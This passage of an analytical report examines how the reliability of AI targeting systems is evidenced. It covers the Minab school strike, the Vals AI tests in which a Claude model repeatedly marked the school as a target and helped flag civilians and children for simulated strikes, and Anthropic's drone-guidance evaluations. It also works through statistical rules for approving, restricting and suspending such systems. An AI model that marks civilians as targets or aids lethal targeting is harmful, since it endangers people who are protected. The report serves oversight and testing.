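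Public reporting does not establish whether any model processed a picture of the school, what it output if it did, or how closely a person checked the recommendation. Some publications offer conjecture instead. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the error. It is an incident database entry whose summary is labeled "AI generated". The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this is also unconfirmed because the Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, a US television station. In November a Pentagon official still declined to comment because of an ongoing investigation.

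The case shows why the source of the labels matters when reading accuracy figures. If testers had taken the correct labels from the official target database, they would have scored a system as correct for marking the school as a naval facility. The strike doesn't establish the campaign's error rate either, because nobody outside the military can say how many other targets were wrong. One known wrongful strike among the first 1,000 targets shows only that the error rate for those targets was at least 0.1%.

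Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that more AI could prevent such errors, for instance by checking each target against public map services and flagging discrepancies for a person to review. A test published in November 2026 measured whether current models would mark the Minab school as a target when searching recent satellite images.

### The Vals study

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three sets of tests by an independent evaluation company. Models looked for targets in drone images, reported whether people were visible in a longer drone survey, and marked military targets in real satellite images of Minab.

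The satellite test used public images from 2024 and 2025, when a wall had separated the school from the military compound for years. Models marked targets with coordinates or boxes, sometimes with a limit of three. An answer counted as an error if a box covered the school or a point fell within its outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. In 32 standard trials per model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school 22 times and OpenAI's models never did, according to a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV as *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

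If the trials were independent, 22 of 32 would be a rate of 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 84%. For a model with no errors in 32 trials, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 8.9%.

So "never marked the school" is compatible with marking it about once in 11 attempts.

However, the trials were not independent, because they all showed the same school and used the same few images. If the correlation between trials is just 0.1, 32 trials give about as much information as eight independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate after 32 trials without an error rises from 9% to 31%. The trials are also a sample of only one school for estimating how often a model marks schools near military bases. Showing that this rate is below 1% would require testing 299 different schools without an error. The researchers also chose this school because US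 forces had struck it, so it is not a random example, and newer models may have learned about the site from news reports.

The gap between 22 and 0 is still far too large to be due to chance on these images. But a model can score zero either because it recognised the school or because it marked very little. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of its satellite responses, compared with 6% for Opus 4.5, a version from a year earlier. The older model marked targets so rarely that it could hardly have marked the school often. The OpenAI models' zero also did not hold when the wording changed. In another 32 trials each on the same site, three of them marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times.

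An error rate also depends on its unit. The 69% is a rate per response about one school. If an image showed 300 civilian buildings, including the school, and the model never marked any of the others, the same responses would give a false-alarm rate of about 0.23% per building, which sounds much better. The count also mixes two kinds of mistake. The model may take the school itself for a target, or it may draw too large a box around the neighbouring compound and cover the school. A weapon aimed at the box's centre could have very different results in the two cases.

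In the drone test, the researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine in 3D software and saved images from almost 200 camera positions. The battlefield contained soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. In nearly 400 simulations, models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. The researchers knew the right answers because they had placed every figure themselves. But most of the images were artificial, and the scenes contained many protected people by design, so the error rates can't be applied to real drone video.

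In the survey test, models reported whether an image showed a person, and a simulated strike followed each positive report. Opus 5.5 helped to identify four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. The test mostly did not measure identification accuracy, since each report that a person was there may have been correct. The harm came from treating "person" as though it meant "target", which better recognition of people would not fix. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a separate benchmark, uses a "civilian target rate" to measure how language models choose targets in a simulated conflict, so its results should not be compared with error rates from image recognition.

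Vals AI states that it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real US military work. Its researchers had no access to the versions that companies make for governments, and they did not compare the models with human analysts. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real operation. That limit is fair, but a model that wrongly marks a walled-off school in recent images still needs another safeguard if anyone wants to use its image recognition to find targets, whatever caused the error.

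### Anthropic's own evaluations

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published two months earlier, reports tests of a different set of skills. Language models wrote software to guide a simulated drone into a vehicle. The table gives the share of launches that hit for two Anthropic models and for Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

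| Setting | Claude Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle in bright colours | 80% | 70% | 15% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Vehicle in dull colours | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 1.6% |

A careless summary could truthfully give Opus 5's accuracy as either 80% or 20%. Even the average is a poor guide to performance on a real battlefield, because it weights the nine settings equally. None of the models could consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys, and an enemy would try to make those the usual conditions.

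The 60 launches in each setting came from only five attempts to write the software, with 12 launches per attempt. Launches from the same attempt used closely related versions of one program, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Opus 5's 8% hit rate against dull-coloured vehicles represents five hits, which could all have come from one good attempt.

The test also leaves out target selection. Each launch began with a box drawn around the right vehicle, and the software only had to keep track of it. A hit rate of 100% would therefore not measure how often a system mistakes a bus for a launcher.

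Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, since they had no internet access and no human partner. That is reasonable for its purpose of judging how much the models could help people who want to misuse them. But reliability in real use could be lower than the results suggest, because the simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones and real hardware can fail in other ways.

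Other tests in the series concerned finding people and places. Mythos Preview estimated where 6,000 outdoor photographs had been taken, with a median error of 37 km, and placed 23.7% of them within 1 km of the true location. With that many photographs, the sampling error on the 23.7% is about one percentage point either way. The best human players of a geography game had a median error of 151 km, but they saw different pictures and could look around the scene. An estimate that is off by 37 km may help an investigator who has no other lead, but it is too imprecise for aiming a weapon.

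One test of whether models could locate people from their written posts used tweets from 2010, which the models could have seen in training. To check for this, Anthropic gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and no model did better than always guessing New York. Given the posts, at least one of six models reliably placed 135 of 1,697 users (8%) within 1 km of home. Any single model's rate was probably lower, because a user counted if just one of the six succeeded. Anthropic judged that 23 of the 135 were mostly lucky guesses, a check that few publishers of accuracy figures report.

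Anthropic's best-known claim about reliability, that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", comes from *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), not from any of these evaluations. Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote the statement two days before the Minab strike to explain why Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on military use. A spokesperson repeated the point in November in response to the Vals study.

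Amodei's statement covers only weapons that select and engage targets without a person. He supported partially autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was already using Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. He gave no error rate for the models and no standard that they fail to meet. The drone results from September fit his judgement, but they measure how well software follows a chosen vehicle, while the errors he warned about include choosing the wrong one. To test the claim, someone would have to give the models a representative set of harmless objects and count the false alarms.

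## How to approve, restrict and monitor a system

A test report gives upper bounds on a system's error rates. Whoever approves the system then has to decide what it may do at those rates, and where. An approval that names only the product is too broad, because the evidence covers one software version at one alert threshold, with particular sensors and operating conditions. The approval should list all of these, along with the system's role, an expiry date and the person who can suspend it.

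### How much proof each role needs

A hypothetical counter-drone battery guards an airbase and examines 20,000 harmless objects each month, such as friendly aircraft, birds and hobby drones. The government will accept an average of one wrongful shot every ten years, during which the battery will examine 2.4 million harmless objects. The false-alarm limit must be stricter if people stop fewer of the machine's false alarms.

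| Role | What people do about a false alarm | Limit on the false-alarm rate | Clean trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns a person | Identify the object by other means | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Recommends a target | Reject 98% of false alarms | 1 in 48,000 | 144,000 |
| Fires unless a person objects | Stop half of false engagements in time | 1 in 1.2 million | 3.6 million |
| Fires alone | Nothing | 1 in 2.4 million | 7.2 million |

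The limit in the first row assumes that the crew has time to check 20 false alarms a month. The other three limits come from the limit on wrongful shots. At this base, it would take 30 years for 7.2 million harmless objects to pass by.

The human share also needs proof. To show with 95% confidence that operators accept at most 2% of false alarms, testers would need to see them reject 149 false alarms in a row. If testers also establish the software's bound at 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both bounds hold is only 90%. Establishing each bound at 97.5% confidence raises it back to 95%.

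Systems with more autonomy also need more kinds of evidence. For a system that only warns, an independent test set and a separate count of misses may be enough. A system that recommends targets also needs an operator trial with planted false alarms. Before a system is allowed to fire unless someone objects, testers should measure how often ordinary crews stop a false engagement in time, and should run the system with a silent transponder or a dead data link. If the crews' performance has not been measured, the system should meet the limit for one that fires without supervision.

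### Restrictions that reduce the proof required

Few forces could run 7.2 million trials, but a force can reduce the number of harmless objects the system can shoot at. Suppose the battery may fire alone only during attacks on the base, which average ten hours a month, and may not fire into the return corridors, which hold 90% of the harmless traffic.

| Restriction | Harmless objects at risk in ten years | Clean trials at 95% confidence |
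|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 7.2 million |
| Armed for ten hours a month | 33,000 | 100,000 |
| Same, and no firing into return corridors | 3,300 | 10,000 |

Together, these two restrictions cut the number of trials by a factor of 720. But the 10,000 objects have to resemble those present during an attack, when jets take off in a hurry and jamming may block transponder signals. Tracks recorded on quiet afternoons are therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform during those ten hours.

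The restrictions also have to work. If the corridor rule fails for 1% of the objects inside, about 300 more objects are at risk over the ten years, which is tolerable. But if GPS jamming shifts the whole corridor on the battery's map, the rule may fail for nearly every object inside at once.

Limiting the types of target a system can attack mainly reduces the harm from each error. For example, a battery that can fire only at objects too small to carry a person may still destroy a hobby drone, but it should not kill a pilot. The government can therefore accept more errors, but it still has to test how reliably the sensor measures size.

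A cap on the number of engagements limits how much damage a repeating fault can do before somebody notices, but it doesn't change the chance of a first wrongful shot. The cap can also help an enemy. If a battery must stop after four shots until a person releases more, an enemy who sends five drones benefits, so commanders need a quick way to release more shots.

### Staged release

A force can collect much of its evidence at the base itself, before the system's errors can hurt anyone.

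In *silent running*, the system processes live data alongside the human crews, but its alerts go only to a log. One base would take just over seven months to reach the 144,000 objects needed for the advisory role. Eight bases could do it within a month if they do not all watch the same kinds of traffic. Analysts check every alert against flight records and other sensors. Attacks are rare, so testers also fly their own drones at the base to measure how often the system misses them. If the software exceeds its limit, it goes back to the developers, and the count for the corrected version starts at zero.

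In the *advice* stage, crews see the alerts and decide what to do. Testers keep planting false alarms, on consoles that cannot fire. If they plant 300 every three months, crews who accept 2% of them would accept six on average, and 13 or more less than 1% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to return to silent running if crews accept 13 or more in that period.

*Supervised firing* can begin with the launchers disconnected, so that testers can count how many false engagements the operators stop in time. Live firing follows, at first only during restricted hours. After one wrongful shot, every battery with the same software should go back to only advising operators, because they all share the fault. A false engagement that an operator stops should count as a failure in any later decision to let the system fire alone, even though nobody gets hurt.

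Switching to a fallback mode can itself be dangerous. After the first Patriot shootdown in 2003, commanders put launchers on standby as a precaution, but after a later order to get ready, one fired a missile. A force may also lack the staff to return to working by hand if its targeting cell has shrunk from 2,000 people to 20. The approval should therefore name the fallback mode and the staff it requires, and crews should rehearse it.

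### When false alarms should suspend a system

Suppose the battery has approval to warn its crew, with a false-alarm limit of 0.1%. In a month with 20,000 harmless objects, a system exactly at the limit would raise 20 false alarms on average, but chance will produce more in some months. If false alarms are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A system at the limit then has a 1.35% chance of 31 or more in a month and a 0.8% chance of 32 or more. If the force accepts at most a 1% risk of suspending such a system unfairly, it should suspend the system when a month's count reaches 32.

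| True false-alarm rate | Expected false alarms in a month | Chance of 32 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10 | almost none |
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.8% |
| 0.15% | 30 | 38% |
| 0.2% | 40 | 91% |

The rule catches a doubled rate quickly but is slow to catch smaller increases. At a rate of 0.15%, the chance of a suspension within three months is 76%. If many units use the rule, it will also suspend some unfairly. With 30 batteries exactly at the limit, it would suspend one by chance about every four months.

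The number of false alarms that triggers suspension must rise with traffic, but less than proportionally, because chance variation grows more slowly than the average number of false alarms. In a month with 40,000 harmless objects, the battery should be suspended at 56 false alarms, not at the 64 that proportional scaling would give.

A good system may deteriorate badly before it reaches the limit of 32 false alarms a month. If the battery averaged eight a month during silent running, a month with 20 would be within the limit, but chance alone would produce that many only about once in 4,000 months. A second trigger at 16 would start an investigation without suspending the system.

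Staff should also count false alarms by type of object. If 200 of the 20,000 objects are ambulance helicopters, a system at the limit would flag an average of 0.2 of them a month. Three or more in one month would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time, so staff should then suspend the system around such helicopters, even if it raised only ten false alarms in total that month. Staff should treat 15 alarms from one flock of gulls as closer to one event than to 15 separate ones.

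At its limit, the version that fires alone for ten hours a month would average 0.008 false alarms a month. The chance of even one in any month would be less than 1%, so the first false alarm should suspend the system.

These triggers work only if someone finds out which alerts were false. Unresolved alerts should count as false until somebody shows otherwise, or a unit could avoid suspension by not investigating. Someone should also check any month with no false alerts, since the crew may have raised the threshold or switched the alerts off.

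### Whether current rules give a number

None of the main rules on military AI sets a general false-alarm rate.

The US Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack are exempt from this approval, so the battery in this example might not need it. All weapons the directive covers must undergo realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. They must also keep engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. The directive calls for failures to be kept to "acceptable levels" but leaves others to define them.

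President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary until 3 September to complete it and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, to be reviewed before any publication. It defines reliability as performing as required "without failure, under given conditions", but specifies no failure rate. It helps with version control by requiring that no company be able to materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

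The memorandum calls for both faster adoption and rigorous testing, so much depends on the new directive, and opinions differ on the likely result. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, points to the demand for rigorous testing as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. Senator Gallego feared that a quick rewrite of the directive would shorten testing.

The U.S. Department of Defense manual for operational tests of AI, DoDM 5000.101, requires test plans to include a way to spot changes in the design or environment that call for new tests. Test organisations must support automatic alerts or shut-offs for fielded systems, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual requires metrics such as precision and recall but sets no values for them.

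The manual also has a large gap, because it does not apply to generative AI, which includes large language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The department says it will extend the manual when test procedures for these methods mature. Until then, the manual covers an image classifier in Maven but not a language model that summarises intelligence or ranks targets in the same system. Other testing rules may still apply to that language model, although they were not written for it.

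JSP 936 (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, makes named senior officers responsible for AI risks and calls for closer scrutiny as the risks grow. It leaves individual projects to set acceptable error rates.

Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review new weapons under Article 36 to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy instead. Article 36 does not prescribe a test method, so the reliability of a review depends on the quality of the test report it uses.

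At the UN, states negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one of them can block agreement. The expert group's mandate ran up to the convention's review conference in November 2026. In September, US and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" from the draft. Even with those words, an agreement based on the draft would not have given testers an error rate to test against. *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, a UN News item reposted by kolaking, reports that in October the head of the UN's disarmament research institute was still planning a lexicon to settle what terms such as "autonomy" and "safety" mean.

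These rules set no universal limit, which is defensible because the right limit for the battery varies more than a thousandfold with its role alone. But they do not clearly require a programme to publish the limit it chose, or to choose one before seeing the results.

### Who checks the tests

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office, judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, a Defense News article summarising an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog.

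The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. That is about four programmes per post, compared with two before the cut. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or been cancelled, but the office also closed two directorates, one covering missile defence and the other emerging technologies.

Oversight is thinnest where AI systems are likely to appear. The Pentagon has a fast track, the "middle tier of acquisition", for prototypes and quick fielding. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active fast-track efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Its staff warned that the services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress should require the office to oversee such programmes.

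GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults but no case in which one had reached troops. The services also run their own tests, so the other 95 or so efforts may have been tested, but they lack a check by people independent of the service that wants the weapon.

A second audit, in October 2026, covered ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials on six said that they had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). That may be a good sign, because a team that looks for risks usually finds some. More worryingly, four officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, and a suspension rule can't work if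 nobody counts the false alarms.

GAO selected the ten projects, and some were at an early stage, so these shares do not generalize to the 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The office that promotes the principles is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

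### The dispute over speed

Hegseth has argued for speed, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument has some merit. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that 79 major programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, and an enemy's drones would change many times in that period. Soldiers die while they wait for better defences, as six did at Port Shuaiba in March 2026.

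A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 applies this view to defences against drones. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and weigh it alongside the risk of using the system. ExecutiveGov reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, and that a requester who gets no answer within 30 days must notify the secretary's office. A corrected version of 5 November has officials record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo does not loosen the rules on when troops may use these systems.

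Critics doubt that the time saved is worth the loss of independent checks. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the testing office "reckless and damaging". GAO's 2025 report also questions how much delay testing causes. Programme officials often blame testing for delays that began with unrealistic plans and that testing only revealed. Involving the final testers from the start can shorten the last round of testing without dropping any tests.

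The decision should also account for the harm from delay, which can be estimated. Suppose the new battery would save one life every four months, so a three-month test would mean 0.75 additional deaths on average. Suppose also that an undiscovered fault would kill two people aboard friendly aircraft over the same three months. Using the battery immediately is better than waiting as long as the chance of such a fault is below 37.5% (0.75 / 2).

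There are usually options between full use and none. If the battery only advises, and crews reject 98% of its false alarms, the expected loss from a fault falls from 2 lives to 0.04. Early use as an adviser then makes sense even if a fault is quite likely, provided that advice brings a good part of the benefit of full use. The memo similarly allows interim and time-limited approvals where tests suggest "low or manageable" risk. It would be safer if it set a number for "low" and required each interim approval to state the system's role.

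The paperwork also makes approval easier than refusal. An official who refuses must send the task force a signed explanation, but the department's account describes no such duty for one who approves. If both had to record the false-alarm rate they assumed and their evidence for it, reviewers could later compare their mistakes.

### When earlier test data can be reused

The memo tells officials to use test results that another service or agency has already accepted. According to the press release *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the services may repeat a system's weapons safety review for the same configuration and use only if a material change has added a risk.

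Reusing earlier test results at a new site is statistically sound if the software version and alert threshold are the same, and the objects and conditions in the tests match those at the new site or testers can reweight the results to match. The developers must also not have used the data to correct the model, and the record must cover every test, including failed ones.

When these conditions hold, repeating a test wastes time. If three bases each record a different set of 1,000 harmless objects without a false alarm, they can pool their results to support a limit of 0.1% on the false-alarm rate, which none of them could do alone.

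The second condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an inland base tests the battery on 3,000 harmless objects, 60 of them gulls, with no false alarms. A coastal base, where gulls make up 60% of the objects, wants to use the result. From 60 gulls, it can conclude only that the false-alarm rate on gulls is below about 4.9%, so the overall rate at the coast could be as high as 3%, or 600 false alarms a month. The coastal base can keep the results for everything else and test about 2,940 more gulls.

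The press release's phrase "same system, configuration and use case" comes close to the first two conditions if officials read "configuration" to include the software version and "use case" to include the local mix of objects. The exception for material changes is riskier because it seems to require somebody to identify a new risk before repeating a review. Nobody knows what new risks a retrained neural network has until they test it, so retraining should automatically count as a material change.

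Selective records can also make a bad system look proven. This can happen when ten bases test a system and only the passes circulate, or when a developer repeats a failed test until the system passes. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the counter-drone task force will hold technical data and hazard assessments for safety reviews. The task force could prevent selective reporting by requiring units to register each test before they run it and to submit every result.
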